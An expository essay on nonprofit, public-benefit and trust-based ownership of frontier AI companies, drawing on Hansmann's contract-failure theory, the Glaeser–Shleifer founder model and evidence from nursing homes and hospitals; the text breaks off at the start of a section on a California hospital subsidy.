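# Nonprofit and public-benefit ownership of frontier AI companies

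## What it means to own an AI company

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Most are ordinary business corporations or parts of one, but two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, have a hybrid form. This is a legal structure that lets a company take investors' money but gives its stated mission legal force or gives people responsible for that mission some control. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic chooses most of those directors.

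When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said it expected the usual rules of corporate governance to serve people outside a company less well the more the company's business affects them. It thought AI might affect outsiders more than anything before it. This reasoning implies that a different owner would make different decisions. To judge whether that is true, we need to know what an owner is and which decisions an owner makes.

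### The two rights of an owner

In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann (2006) defined a firm's owners as the people who have both the right to control the firm and the right to receive its net earnings. Control is the power to choose the firm's directors and, through them, to decide matters that no contract covers. Net earnings, also called residual earnings, are the income left after the firm has paid all fixed claims, such as wages, rent and interest.

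The reason to give the same people both control and earnings is incentives. People who control a firm but get none of its earnings have little reason to increase them, and may run the firm wastefully. People who invest without getting control risk having the firm gamble with their capital or hand it out. Hansmann explains investor ownership largely by this second risk.

Suppose a firm called Larch sells translation software. It takes in $10 million a year and owes $9 million of that to staff, suppliers and lenders. Ana holds all the shares, so she elects the directors and is entitled to the remaining $1 million. She then has Larch create one extra share, which pays no dividend but elects all the directors, and gives it to Ben. Ana still receives the $1 million, but Ben now decides who runs the firm. By Hansmann's definition, neither of them owns Larch, because Ana has only the right to its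 profit and Ben has only the right to control it. If Ana later surrendered her shares and Larch became a nonprofit, no one would have a claim on the $1 million. Ben and his board could spend it on Larch's purposes but could not pay it to themselves, because the law bars a nonprofit from paying its surplus to those who control it, a rule called the nondistribution constraint.

Suppose Larch has a new product ready in March, and six more months of tests would cost $400,000 in lost surplus. If Ana is in charge, she decides on the delay and pays for it, whereas if Ben is in charge, he decides and she still pays. Ben has no financial reason to hurry, to wait, or to notice if the tests are useless. Splitting the two rights removes a financial motive without replacing it, so the firm depends on Ben's conscience, any legal duties he has, and anyone who can remove him. Hansmann gives a similar account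 of nonprofit managers, who have no profit to earn and work from pride, professionalism and attachment to the organisation's goals.

In Hansmann's definition, control means formal control, the legal right to decide. He observes that when a company has many small shareholders, they may use their votes so weakly that the managers in effect appoint themselves. Real control, the ability to make a decision stick, can lie with people who have no votes. For example, Ben may have the legal right to dismiss Larch's chief executive but find that the engineers would leave with her.

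### From ordinary corporation to state agency

An ordinary corporation gives its investors both the right to choose who runs it and the right to its surplus earnings. A state agency gives both rights to the government. Four other forms lie between these two. A public benefit corporation (PBC) leaves both rights with stockholders and changes only what the directors must take into account. A capped-profit company limits its investors' returns to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and the excess goes to a nonprofit. In a nonprofit-controlled company, outside stockholders share in the earnings, but a nonprofit picks the board. An operating nonprofit does the work itself and has no stockholders.

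| Form | Who chooses the directors | Who gets the surplus | Who can sue or intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Stockholders | Stockholders | Stockholders |
| Public benefit corporation | Stockholders, though the charter may give a special class of stock the power | Stockholders | Over the duty to balance interests, only stockholders with 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less |
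| Capped-profit company | Whoever the founding agreement names; at OpenAI, the nonprofit | Investors up to the cap, then a nonprofit | Investors, under their contracts; the state attorney general, through the nonprofit |
| Nonprofit-controlled company | The nonprofit's board | All stockholders in proportion, often including the nonprofit | Stockholders; the state attorney general, through the nonprofit |
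| Operating nonprofit | Usually the sitting board | No one; it stays in the organisation's work | The state attorney general |
| State agency | Elected officials or their appointees | The treasury | The legislature, the courts, and voters at elections |

Regulators and injured customers can act against a company of any of these forms under general law. The last column covers only the powers that come with each form. A company can also combine forms. OpenAI had both a profit cap and nonprofit control from 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, since October 2025 all stockholders have held the same ordinary stock with no cap, and the company is both a PBC and nonprofit-controlled.

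Ownership structures that give investors less do not automatically give bystanders more. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, which governs most of the PBCs relevant here, requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's stated public benefit and the best interests of people its conduct materially affects. But this requirement creates no duty to those people. Someone harmed by an AI product cannot sue to enforce it unless they also hold enough shares.

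The outsider who can step in at a nonprofit is the state attorney general, who polices charities. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), who campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, report in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that California's attorney general approved it only in return for binding commitments. But the attorney general decides whether to use this power, and the public cannot compel its use.

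### Why the owner matters for safety

Ownership of an AI company matters because no contract or regulation can settle in advance how the company trains and releases its models. Someone has to decide whether to start training the next model before the tests on the last one are complete, how much computing power to spend on safety research, and whether a worrying but ambiguous result justifies a month's delay. Hansmann calls the discretion that contracts leave open "residual control rights", which belong to the owners or the managers they designate. In a corporation, stockholders elect the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company knowing that the directors can fire them. But Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found it unclear from Anthropic's prospectus for investors who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly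 dangerous model.

Much therefore depends on what the person with discretion stands to lose. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke. Anthropic pointed out that many customers, workers and suppliers can insist on terms that reflect what a deal costs them, but the general public can't because it has no deal with the company.

Suppose that Larch's March release would do $2 million of harm to strangers, and that the extra tests would prevent it. Waiting costs Ana $400,000 and saves the strangers five times as much, but unless a court makes Larch pay, she does better by releasing. Courts can handle a harm of that size, but they help much less when the damage exceeds the firm's assets, because limited liability shields the owners' other property from the firm's creditors. If the harm were $2 billion, the most Ana could lose is Larch.

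The owner has some reason to prevent the harm, though a weak one. Scandals drive customers away, and the owners of AI companies live in the same world as everyone else. In Anthropic's view, public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most day-to-day decisions. If that is right, who owns the company matters mainly in a few extreme decisions, and years of good behaviour in ordinary business are weak evidence of how those decisions would go.

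Hansmann's theory of who ends up owning firms helps to locate the gap. Owners, he argues, nearly always come from a firm's patrons, meaning the people who deal with it as investors, workers, suppliers or customers. The efficient owner is the group *j* for which this sum is smallest:

Oⱼ + Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ

Here Oⱼ is the cost to group *j* of owning the firm, which consists of bearing risk, supervising managers and reaching agreement among themselves. Cᵢⱼ is the cost of contracting for group *i* when group *j* owns the firm. The sum covers only patrons, so it leaves out a person who never bought anything from an AI company but is injured by its model. A company can therefore have efficient owners by this measure and still endanger people who do no business with it.

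A public owner would take into account most of the people an AI company might harm. Hansmann describes democratic government as essentially a form of consumer cooperative, and its members include people who never do business with AI companies. A state laboratory that released a dangerous model would answer to voters whom the model might hurt, and it could delay a release for a year without costing any shareholder a dividend. Officials could decide case by case whether a model was safe enough, so no one would have to define that in a contract. But Hansmann finds that collective decisions grow more costly as the owners' interests diverge, and few groups of owners have interests as varied as an electorate's. The same model could hurt foreigners, who would have no vote. A government may also have military reasons to hurry.

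The case for private ownership starts with innovation. In *State Versus Private Ownership* (1998), Andrei Shleifer argued that the great economists of the 1930s and 1940s missed the dangers of socialism partly because they studied prices and ignored ownership, the source of capitalist incentives to innovate. An owner who keeps the gains from a better model, or from a cheaper way of testing one, has a reason to look for it. In Shleifer's view, governments can pursue many social goals through contracts and regulation without owning anything, and the case for private ownership is stronger still where there is competition, concern for reputation, the option of a private nonprofit, or patronage and corruption in the state. *Public versus Private Ownership*, a review of the wider debate, found the merits of private ownership more ambiguous in theory than in empirical studies, so the argument relies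 on evidence from other industries. Its weakness when applied to AI is its reliance on contracts and regulation, which work when someone can specify what the company must do. Nobody has managed to do that for the hard decisions about training and release.

### Who has which form in December 2026

OpenAI Group PBC is a public benefit corporation (PBC) controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all its directors. According to OpenAI, the Foundation held 26% of the stock when the present structure took effect. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, reported that OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027. Anthropic is also a PBC, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board through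 stock with no economic rights, while a single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. Meta is also an ordinary corporation, and its founder Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a Texas corporation where Elon Musk can elect most of the board through shares with ten votes each.

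Ordinary corporations can also separate voting power from financial stakes, a comparison Lichtenberg (2026) draws in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The hybrids differ in how much money the holder of control stands to gain. Musk and Zuckerberg own a great deal of their companies' stock, so a delay would cost them money, much as it does Ana. The Trust, like Ben, has power over the board but no claim on the earnings. The OpenAI Foundation falls somewhere between. It has power over the board and a very large fortune in OpenAI stock, although Aguilar and Bracy point out that it could sell all of that stock and still control the board.

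Intermediate forms of ownership could combine the strengths of private and public ownership, or weaken both. Supporters hope for a company that innovates as investors would want, under someone who will stop a release when the public needs it stopped. But a controller with no stake in the earnings may tolerate waste, and may still give in when investors and staff with billions of dollars at stake press for a launch. The company would then have lost some of a private owner's discipline without gaining a public owner's concern for bystanders.

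## Contract failure and the ban on distributing profits

Nonprofits are common, even though becoming one removes a powerful motive for running a firm well. Hansmann's *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (1981) cited surveys suggesting that as many as a fifth of all corporations in the United States were nonprofit. His *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) offered what became the leading economic explanation. Some buyers and donors cannot tell whether they got the quality they paid for, so an ordinary contract does not protect them, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. They have reason to prefer a nonprofit because the ban on distributing profits, known as the nondistribution constraint, leaves it little to gain by cheating them.

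### Why buyers might trust a seller who cannot take the profit

Suppose Larch sells translations as well as software, and a manufacturer pays it $10,000 for a Finnish version of a safety manual. Nobody at the manufacturer reads Finnish, so it cannot judge the work. Larch would have to pay a second translator $2,000 to check it. If Ana owns Larch and skips the check, she keeps the $2,000. If Larch is a nonprofit run by Ben, the money stays in the organization. Ben could spend it on a desk for his office, but he would probably rather have the money himself. He therefore gains less than Ana does by skipping the check, and a manufacturer that understands this will prefer the nonprofit.

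Each step can fail. The quality may be easy to judge, or Ana may fear for her reputation. Ben may skimp because he is lazy, or find a way to pay himself. The manufacturer also has to know that Larch is a nonprofit and believe that someone enforces the ban.

Hansmann applied the argument to donors as well as customers, because he saw a donation as a kind of purchase. Someone who gives to the Red Cross, for example, is trying to buy disaster relief for other people. His clearest case is a firm that promises to deliver a hundred pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for every $10 it receives. The person paying never meets the children, so an owner could send half the milk, or none, and keep the difference.

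Public goods, such as listener-supported radio or research on heart disease, raise a similar problem. They cost about as much to provide for one person as for many, and people can enjoy them without paying. A listener who gives $50 to a station can't tell from its broadcasts whether her money improved the programmes or someone pocketed it, since the station would have been on the air anyway.

Hansmann's remaining case is complex personal services, such as nursing homes, day care, schools and hospitals. The customer receives the service but may be unable to assess it. Nursing-home residents are often too ill to judge their care, and hospital patients have to depend heavily on the people treating them. Many of these nonprofits rely on fees and receive few donations.

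Hansmann conceded that the nonprofit form has drawbacks. A nonprofit can't sell shares that carry a right to profits, so it can't raise money as a growing business would. It may also have trouble borrowing enough, which Hansmann thought was the best available argument for exempting nonprofits from income tax. The tax scholar Daniel Shaviro (1997) pointed out in *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* that it is also hard to move money out of the nonprofit sector. If the philanthropists John and Catherine MacArthur had left their fortune to the car industry, he argued, it would have flowed out again once returns fell. Because they left it to a foundation, it stays in charity whether or not charity is still the best use for it.

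The ban also encourages waste, because it weakens the motive to economise as well as to cut corners. Hansmann called the nonprofit form "a rather crude consumer protection device", and expected to find it only where the risk of being cheated was serious enough to justify its drawbacks.

### What the ban still allows

Despite its name, a nonprofit may earn a profit, even a large one. It may pay reasonable compensation for labour and capital, so its chief executive can draw a high salary and its lenders can collect interest. It can save a surplus for years, or spend it on growth, which tends to bring managers bigger staffs and more prestige. It can also give them free meals, short working days, long holidays and good offices. The theory can still hold even with these loopholes, as long as managers value such benefits less than cash. If Ben could turn the whole $2,000 into salary, he would have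 the same incentives as Ana.

The ban also doesn't determine which of its purposes a nonprofit spends its money on. In *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982), the law professor Ira Ellman collected examples, many of them from the economist Estelle James. He reported that many universities made a profit on undergraduate teaching and spent it on research and graduate education. The Metropolitan Opera used profits from ballet to pay for opera, and New York University's law school once owned a profitable noodle factory. None of this enriches the people who control the nonprofit, but a student who picks a nonprofit college to avoid enriching owners may still be overpaying to fund research she takes no part in.

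Hansmann wanted the law to stop some of this. In his view, a hospital that overcharges some patients to fund research its doctors enjoy fails in its duty to those patients, unless it can show that the policy serves patients as a class. Ellman answered that such a rule would invite endless lawsuits over what each service costs, and that traditional charity law lets managers divide money among charitable purposes as they see fit. On that reading of the law, the ban keeps owners from profiting by overcharging customers, but managers can still overcharge them to fund other charitable work the managers favor.

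Enforcement is another weak point. A director can take some of a nonprofit's surplus without a dividend by selling it overpriced supplies. Hansmann therefore favoured a strict rule against deals between a nonprofit and its directors, and wanted to let donors and customers sue. Ellman doubted that most donors would find it worthwhile to police such rules. That leaves enforcement to state attorneys general, and he noted that states often decline to fund it adequately.

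### A model of the founder's choice

Hansmann's argument explains why a buyer might want a nonprofit, but not why anyone would found one and give up the profits. In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001), the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer showed that even a selfish founder might do so. In their model, buyers pay more to a seller who has less reason to cheat them, and the higher price can make up for the lost profits.

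The founder first chooses a legal form, then sells one unit of a product, and only then decides how good to make it. Buyers may be perfectly able to recognise bad quality when it arrives. What matters is that no court can verify it, so they can't enforce a promise about it. They pay a price based on the quality they expect, q̂:

P = z − m(q* − q̂)

Here q* is full quality, z is what buyers would pay for it, and m is the amount they knock off for each unit of quality they expect to be missing. Glaeser and Shleifer allow production costs of any kind that rise faster and faster with quality; a simple choice is q²/2. Skimping also costs the founder b(q* − q), which is not a cash cost. It can be guilt, or damage to the founder's standing. A for-profit founder keeps the surplus in cash. A nonprofit founder has to spend it on perks, which are worth only a fraction d as much. Their payoffs are:

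For-profit: P − q²/2 − b(q* − q)

Nonprofit: d(P − q²/2) − b(q* − q)

By the time the founder chooses q, the buyer has paid and P is fixed. Another small improvement in quality costs q per unit and saves b per unit in guilt. A for-profit founder therefore improves the product until q = b. A nonprofit founder feels only a fraction d of the cost, so she goes on until dq = b, which gives q = b/d. Since d is less than one, this is higher. (The formula holds as long as b/d is no more than q*, because nobody can exceed full quality.)

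Buyers foresee all this and pay accordingly. Putting each quality back into the payoffs shows that the founder does better with a nonprofit only if:

z − mq* < b²/(2d)

The left side is the price buyers would pay for a product of zero quality, so the nonprofit form suits products that are nearly worthless when their quality is low.

Take b = 1, d = 0.5, q* = 2 and m = 4. A for-profit founder delivers quality 1 and a nonprofit founder delivers quality 2. Whether the founder wants to be a nonprofit then depends on z:

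| Price of full quality (z) | Form | Quality | Price received | Surplus | Founder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | For-profit | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 |
| 8 | Nonprofit | 2 | 8 | 6 | half of 6 = 3 |
| 12 | For-profit | 1 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 − 1 = 6.5 |
| 12 | Nonprofit | 2 | 12 | 10 | half of 10 = 5 |

The founder gains 3.5 in both markets from credibly promising better quality: buyers pay 4 more, the founder's guilt falls by 1, and production costs rise by 1.5. But the ban costs the founder half of the nonprofit's surplus, and that half is 3 in the poorer market and 5 in the richer one. Because 5 is more than 3.5, the founder in the richer market rejects the nonprofit form, even though buyers there would pay more for the better product. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, which is an unwelcome prediction for anyone who hopes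 frontier AI companies will adopt the form.

If z stays at 8 but m falls to 1, so that buyers care much less about quality, the for-profit founder gets 5.5 and the nonprofit founder gets 3. The founder does equally well under either form at m = 3.5, better with a nonprofit above that point, and better with a for-profit below it. As printed, Glaeser and Shleifer's proposition reverses this, but their proof and discussion agree with the arithmetic. A founder with more conscience is also more willing to choose the nonprofit form, because the right side of the condition rises with the square of b.

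The ban has to make profits less valuable to founders, but if it does so too much, they won't choose to be nonprofit. If perks were worth only a quarter as much as cash, a nonprofit founder in the poorer market would still deliver full quality, but would get only 1.5 from it and so would choose to be for-profit.

In the model, donations raise a nonprofit's quality by lowering d, the value its founder places on perks. A founder probably enjoys the tenth perk less than the first, so d falls as the nonprofit gets richer, and skimping to save money becomes less attractive. If a gift lowers d from 0.8 to 0.5, quality rises from 1.25 to 2. The same gift to a for-profit founder doesn't change quality, because she still stops at q = b and keeps the money. Glaeser and Shleifer use this to explain why people give to nonprofits even without a tax break, and why state universities, which already have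 public money, have traditionally raised less from donors.

This argument depends on the founder being unable to back out of her commitment. If she could charge the higher price as a nonprofit, then convert the firm into an ordinary business and take the profits, the commitment would not bind her. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made it fairly credible because the law restricts what a converted firm may do with the money, though they acknowledged some abuses.

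### Do customers need the protection, or only donors?

Ellman thought that Hansmann had treated two problems as one. A customer who sends his wife a rose can find out whether she got it. A donor to the aid charity CARE cannot find out what her gift did, even if she flies out and watches the charity hand out food, because it might have handed out the same food without her gift. Ellman called this the problem of monitoring marginal impact and argued that donors, unlike customers, face it.

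He agreed that the ban helps donors, but only up to a point. If donors can't trace the effect of their gifts, a business will keep the money, while a nonprofit has to spend it on something. A university donor who wanted to fund scholarships may end up funding research, but she would still prefer that to enriching an owner.

Ellman thought customers get very little from the ban. He used day care as a test. The psychologist Jamie Newton had surveyed parents in San Francisco, and a substantial majority said it was very easy or moderately easy to judge the quality of a programme. When the parents rated a list of attributes, nonprofit status came last. Ellman added that rules about money would not help parents who could not judge quality, since such rules don't stop a nursery choosing the wrong teachers or toys. Parents who want more say can run a nursery themselves and elect its managers. Ellman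 thought such customer-controlled bodies were a separate type of nonprofit and needed their own law.

The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how confident parents are, and Ellman acknowledged that they might be wrong. Customer control also fails in one of Hansmann's hardest cases, where a nursing-home resident is too ill to judge her care and so can't supervise the board either.

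Glaeser and Shleifer give the best answer to Ellman, and their argument doesn't require customers to be ignorant. Parents may notice in October that the nursery has replaced a good teacher with a cheap one. By then they have paid, their child has made friends, and no judge will rule that the new teacher is worth $3,000 less. The ban makes the switch less tempting because an owner can't pocket the $3,000 saved. It does this without setting any standard of teaching, so it doesn't matter that the rules deal only with money.

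That answer applies only to customers who cannot easily go elsewhere. Competition and reputation protect the rest without the drawbacks of a nonprofit. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest this is why many hospitals are nonprofits while doctors' practices are not, because a patient can get a second opinion more easily than a second hospital. Jewellers sell diamonds for profit, and buyers rely on certificates from the Gemological Institute of America, itself a nonprofit. Glaeser and Shleifer also partly agree with Ellman, calling the need for donations probably the most important reason to choose the nonprofit form. The case for the ban is strong for donors, but for customers it depends on how much they stand to lose and how hard it is to leave.

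### Do nonprofit managers skimp too?

More recently, *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, disputes the claim that nonprofit managers gain less by cheating. It argues against comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain. In its account, both act in their own interest and want more income, more leisure or both. Bad work takes less effort as well as less money. Ben can't pocket the second translator's fee, but he can go home early if he skips the check. Because buyers can see prices but not quality, the market price falls until only the worst quality is worth selling, and the quality of nonprofits' work falls too.

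Glaeser and Shleifer's equations have no separate term for effort, but one is easy to add. Suppose each unit of quality requires effort e from the founder, whatever the legal form. The for-profit founder then chooses q = b − e, and the nonprofit founder chooses q = (b − e)/d. With b = 1, e = 0.4 and d = 0.5, the qualities are 0.6 and 1.2. Both founders deliver less quality than they would without the effort term, as the article predicts, but the nonprofit still delivers twice as much as the for-profit. The comparison that the article rejects is therefore harmless, since each founder is doing what suits her best and the two face different costs.

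If e is as large as b, however, both founders deliver nothing, because dividing zero by d still gives zero. The ban strengthens an existing motive for good work but can't create one, so the article is right about managers who care only about money and an easy life and have no reputation to lose.

The collapse in prices also depends on whether the nonprofit form raises quality. If it does, buyers will pay nonprofits more, because they can see whether a seller is a nonprofit even when they can't see quality, and nonprofits can keep doing good work. If managers have no motive to do good work under either form, buyers have no reason to pay nonprofits more, and prices collapse.

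*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* also questions whether buyers can infer a founder's honesty from the choice to be a nonprofit. An honest founder minds losing the profits less than a greedy one does, but a founder who is both dishonest and inefficient loses even less, because she would never have made much profit. In Glaeser and Shleifer's own model, when producers differ in their costs, the efficient ones tend to choose the for-profit form and the inefficient ones the nonprofit form. Nonprofit status is then poor evidence that a stranger is honest. Glaeser and Shleifer's main argument still holds, because it compares one founder under two sets of rules. Ben will do better work under the ban than without it, even if many other people who run nonprofits are worse than he is.

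To explore where the necessary motive would come from, Shaviro asked why there are no nonprofit car-repair shops. Few purchases involve more contract failure. A driver who comes in for an oil change is told that the engine needs $2,000 of work and has no way to check. Hospitals present much the same problem, and many of them are nonprofits.

Shaviro answered that buyers want to know what will replace the profit motive. Donors and customers know that charity work, scholarship and public radio attract people who care about the work and will accept lower pay to do it. Few people feel that way about repairing gearboxes, so customers would suspect a nonprofit garage of fraud or lack of effort. In the model's terms, b is too low. This also somewhat weakens the article's further claim that supply, meaning the people who want to run nonprofits, drives the sector more than buyers' demand for protection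 does. In Shaviro's account, nonprofits need both, because the ban reassures buyers only if there are people who want to do the job well.

### Purpose as a rival explanation

In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), the law professors Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund argue that Hansmann's theory no longer fits the economy. They list successful businesses controlled by nonprofits or charitable trusts that sell things customers can easily judge, such as Carlsberg's beer, Hershey's chocolate and IKEA's furniture. In Denmark, they report, roughly 1,400 foundations that own businesses account for more than 70% of the value of the stock market. They also doubt that contract failure still explains nonprofit colleges, now that rankings and advisory services describe colleges in detail. Their opening example is Anthropic, and a summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) grouped OpenAI with it "for now".

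Hwang and Lund are puzzled that these organisations survive without shareholders, since standard theory predicts that managers will serve themselves if nobody watches them. They argue that a purpose can serve many of the same functions as shareholders. Managers know what to aim for, employees have a reason to work hard that doesn't depend on bonuses, and other people with an interest in the organisation have something to hold it to. Nonprofit control may also make a business more stable, so that it can plan further ahead.

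Many of Hwang and Lund's most striking examples are not nonprofits in Hansmann's sense. Carlsberg, for example, is a company that pays dividends to its stockholders. A foundation holds the controlling interest and spends its dividends on scientific research, but other stockholders can keep theirs. A theory of consumer trust isn't needed to explain why people buy Carlsberg's beer. Hwang and Lund acknowledge that they group such companies with pure nonprofits because a nonprofit's self-perpetuating board has control in both cases, and they accept that the differences are important. Those differences are decisive for Hansmann's theory because the nondistribution constraint binds the foundation but not the company's other owners.

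The pure nonprofits on their list are weaker counterexamples to contract failure theory. Civica makes generic medicines, whose purity a patient can't test. The American Automobile Association sells roadside help, which drivers can judge, but Hansmann had already classed it with nonprofits controlled by their customers. College rankings tell applicants a lot, but they don't stop a college from replacing seminars with lectures once the students have enrolled and paid.

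Much of the remaining disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. Hansmann asked why donors and customers would want a seller with no owner, while Hwang and Lund ask what keeps a firm with no owner from falling apart. Purpose could easily be what keeps the firm together and also the source of the conscience, b, that Glaeser and Shleifer's model depends on.

The ban on distributing profits may also make an organisation's stated purpose believable, since employees and donors cannot easily check a founder's sincerity. Shaviro noted that nonprofit status can reassure people who would take lower pay for a good cause that the organisation will serve it. Ellman observed that few parents would volunteer at a nursery so that its owner could earn more. If people give their effort on those terms, a company that combines a purpose with profit-taking investors has to persuade them in some other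 way. Hwang and Lund's examples suggest that a brewery can do this, but its customers can taste the beer and lose very little if the purpose turns out to be insincere.

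## How nonprofit, for-profit and state owners behaved in other industries

Nursing homes and hospitals are useful for studying whether ownership changes how an organisation behaves, because nonprofits, companies and governments all run them. If contract failure theory is right, nonprofits should give better care, since patients can rarely judge its quality for themselves. Researchers can't assign owners at random, so they compare existing homes and hospitals and try to correct for other differences.

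### Nursing homes

*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with data from 1965 to 2003, most of them American. In 40 studies, all statistically significant differences favoured nonprofit homes, and in three, all favoured for-profit homes. The other 39 had less consistent results. Some studies counted government homes as nonprofits, but leaving those homes out didn't change the pattern.

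The reviewers also pooled results for the four most common measures of quality. Nonprofit homes had 11% more staff or better-trained staff, a gap equal to about 25 minutes of care per resident per day. Slightly fewer of their residents had pressure ulcers (painful, preventable sores), a difference of about 0.6 percentage points. Nonprofits also used physical restraints less and had fewer failings at inspections, but chance could explain both differences. The staffing gap varied widely between studies for reasons the reviewers couldn't identify, so the average is a poor guide to any particular home.

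For-profit nursing homes might look worse only because they admit frailer people. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) describes two American studies that used distance to address this. Families tend to choose a home nearby, and where they live probably has little to do with how ill the new resident is, so the researchers compared people living closer to a nonprofit home with those living closer to a for-profit one. Across almost 14,000 homes in 2004 and 2005, both studies found that for-profit homes sent residents to hospital more often. One also found that their residents did worse on pain, mobility and everyday functioning.

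Going to hospital exposes a frail resident to infections, falls and delirium, but it saves the nursing home the expense of caring for them through an acute illness. Ronald and colleagues think this saving partly explains the transfers. If so, for-profit homes are more willing to pass a cost on to other people, which resembles the problem of externalities in AI.

The strength of the profit motive seems to matter as well as the legal form. Ronald and colleagues cite a study of 952 for-profit nursing homes in California, in which the most profitable group had more serious violations than any of the three less profitable groups. Cost-cutting might explain the link, since a home that spends less on staff keeps more profit.

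Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied private-equity purchases of nursing homes that were already for-profit. Private-equity firms borrow heavily to buy companies and have strong incentives to raise profits quickly. They bought 1,674 of the roughly 12,400 for-profit homes in the 2000–2017 data. Using patients' distance from the homes to correct for differences between patients, the researchers found that going to a private-equity home raised a short-stay Medicare patient's risk of dying during the stay or the next 90 days by 11%, or about two extra deaths per hundred patients.

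In a simpler comparison, the increase in deaths was only 2%, because the homes took in healthier patients after the buyouts. The increase was proportionally larger among lower-risk patients. Nursing assistants' hours fell by 3%, but the homes employed more registered nurses, who do the most medical parts of the work. Interest payments more than tripled. Gupta and colleagues caution that private-equity firms choose which homes to buy, so buyouts might affect other homes differently. Their comparison included no nonprofits, but their results suggest that two owners with the same legal form can treat patients very differently if one has more to gain from cutting costs.

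Few studies of long-term care homes separate nonprofit homes from government ones. Rahja, Davies and colleagues did so in *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality* (2026), which covers 205,079 older Australians who entered a home between 2013 and 2018. They matched residents of each kind of home with similar residents of the other kinds and followed them for up to a year.

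| Comparison | Risk of death, cities | Risk of death, inner regional areas | Risk of unplanned hospital stay, cities | Risk of unplanned hospital stay, inner regional areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit against nonprofit | 13% higher | 17% higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Government against nonprofit | No clear difference | 20% higher | 18% lower | 32% lower |
| Government against for-profit | No clear difference | No clear difference | 21% lower | 35% lower |

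Nonprofit homes had the lowest death rates and government homes had the lowest rates of hospital stays, but in remote areas neither outcome differed clearly by type of owner. The government homes' result is hard to interpret, because their staff may have caught problems early or may have sent too few people to hospital. Only 4.4% of the residents lived in government homes, and matching can't correct for unrecorded differences. Ronald and colleagues report that government homes often did best in other studies that separated the three types of owner.

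*Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used official audits of 10,168 homes and found that for-profits did worse in five of six categories. For-profits also charged about 10% less, so some families may have received lower quality because they paid less. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* (Winblad, Blomqvist and Karlsson, 2017) found no significant advantage for nonprofits in Sweden. The evidence supports contract failure theory, but the benefit of nonprofit ownership is modest and doesn't appear everywhere.

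### Hospitals

The evidence on hospital deaths points to a smaller difference. The best-known estimate comes from a 2002 meta-analysis by Devereaux and colleagues, which *Does Ownership Matter?* includes in its overview of systematic reviews. The meta-analysis combined 14 American results and found a 2% higher risk of death in for-profit hospitals than in private nonprofit ones (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 3.8%). If 100 of every 1,000 patients would die in a nonprofit hospital, about 102 would die in a for-profit one. Two of the underlying studies found a smaller gap after adjusting for staffing, which suggests that for-profits did worse partly because they employed fewer or less qualified staff.

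Devereaux et al.'s meta-analysis found higher mortality at for-profit hospitals. The economist Brian Ferguson noted in *A Comment on the Devereaux et al. Meta-Analysis of Mortality* (2002) that its 14 results came from 12 studies, so they are somewhat less independent than they appear. More recent figures for heart-attack patients show lower mortality at for-profit hospitals. In *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, 6.26% of patients at for-profit hospitals died during their first stay, compared with 6.53% at nonprofits, but patients treated at for-profit hospitals were more likely to return to hospital within 30 days.

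According to *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said their staffing levels were unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. Ownership seems to affect staffing more clearly than patient survival.

Ownership also affects which services a hospital offers. Psychiatric care and addiction treatment tend to lose money, while heart surgery tends to make it. Jill Horwitz and Austin Nichols examined data from 2,500 urban hospitals and found that government hospitals were 9 percentage points more likely than comparable for-profits to offer relatively unprofitable services, according to Healthcare Dive. Nonprofits were 6.2 points more likely, which puts them closer to government hospitals than to for-profits. Medical Economics noted that the study couldn't determine which type of hospital offered the best mix of services.

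### What hospitals did with a new subsidy

Nonprofits behaved much more like companies when California changed what it paid hospitals. In the 1990s, a state programme gave extra money to hospitals that treated a large share of poor patients. *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) compared how nonprofit, for-profit and government-owned hospitals responded. Because they all faced the same change at the same time, differences in their responses could reveal differences in their motives.

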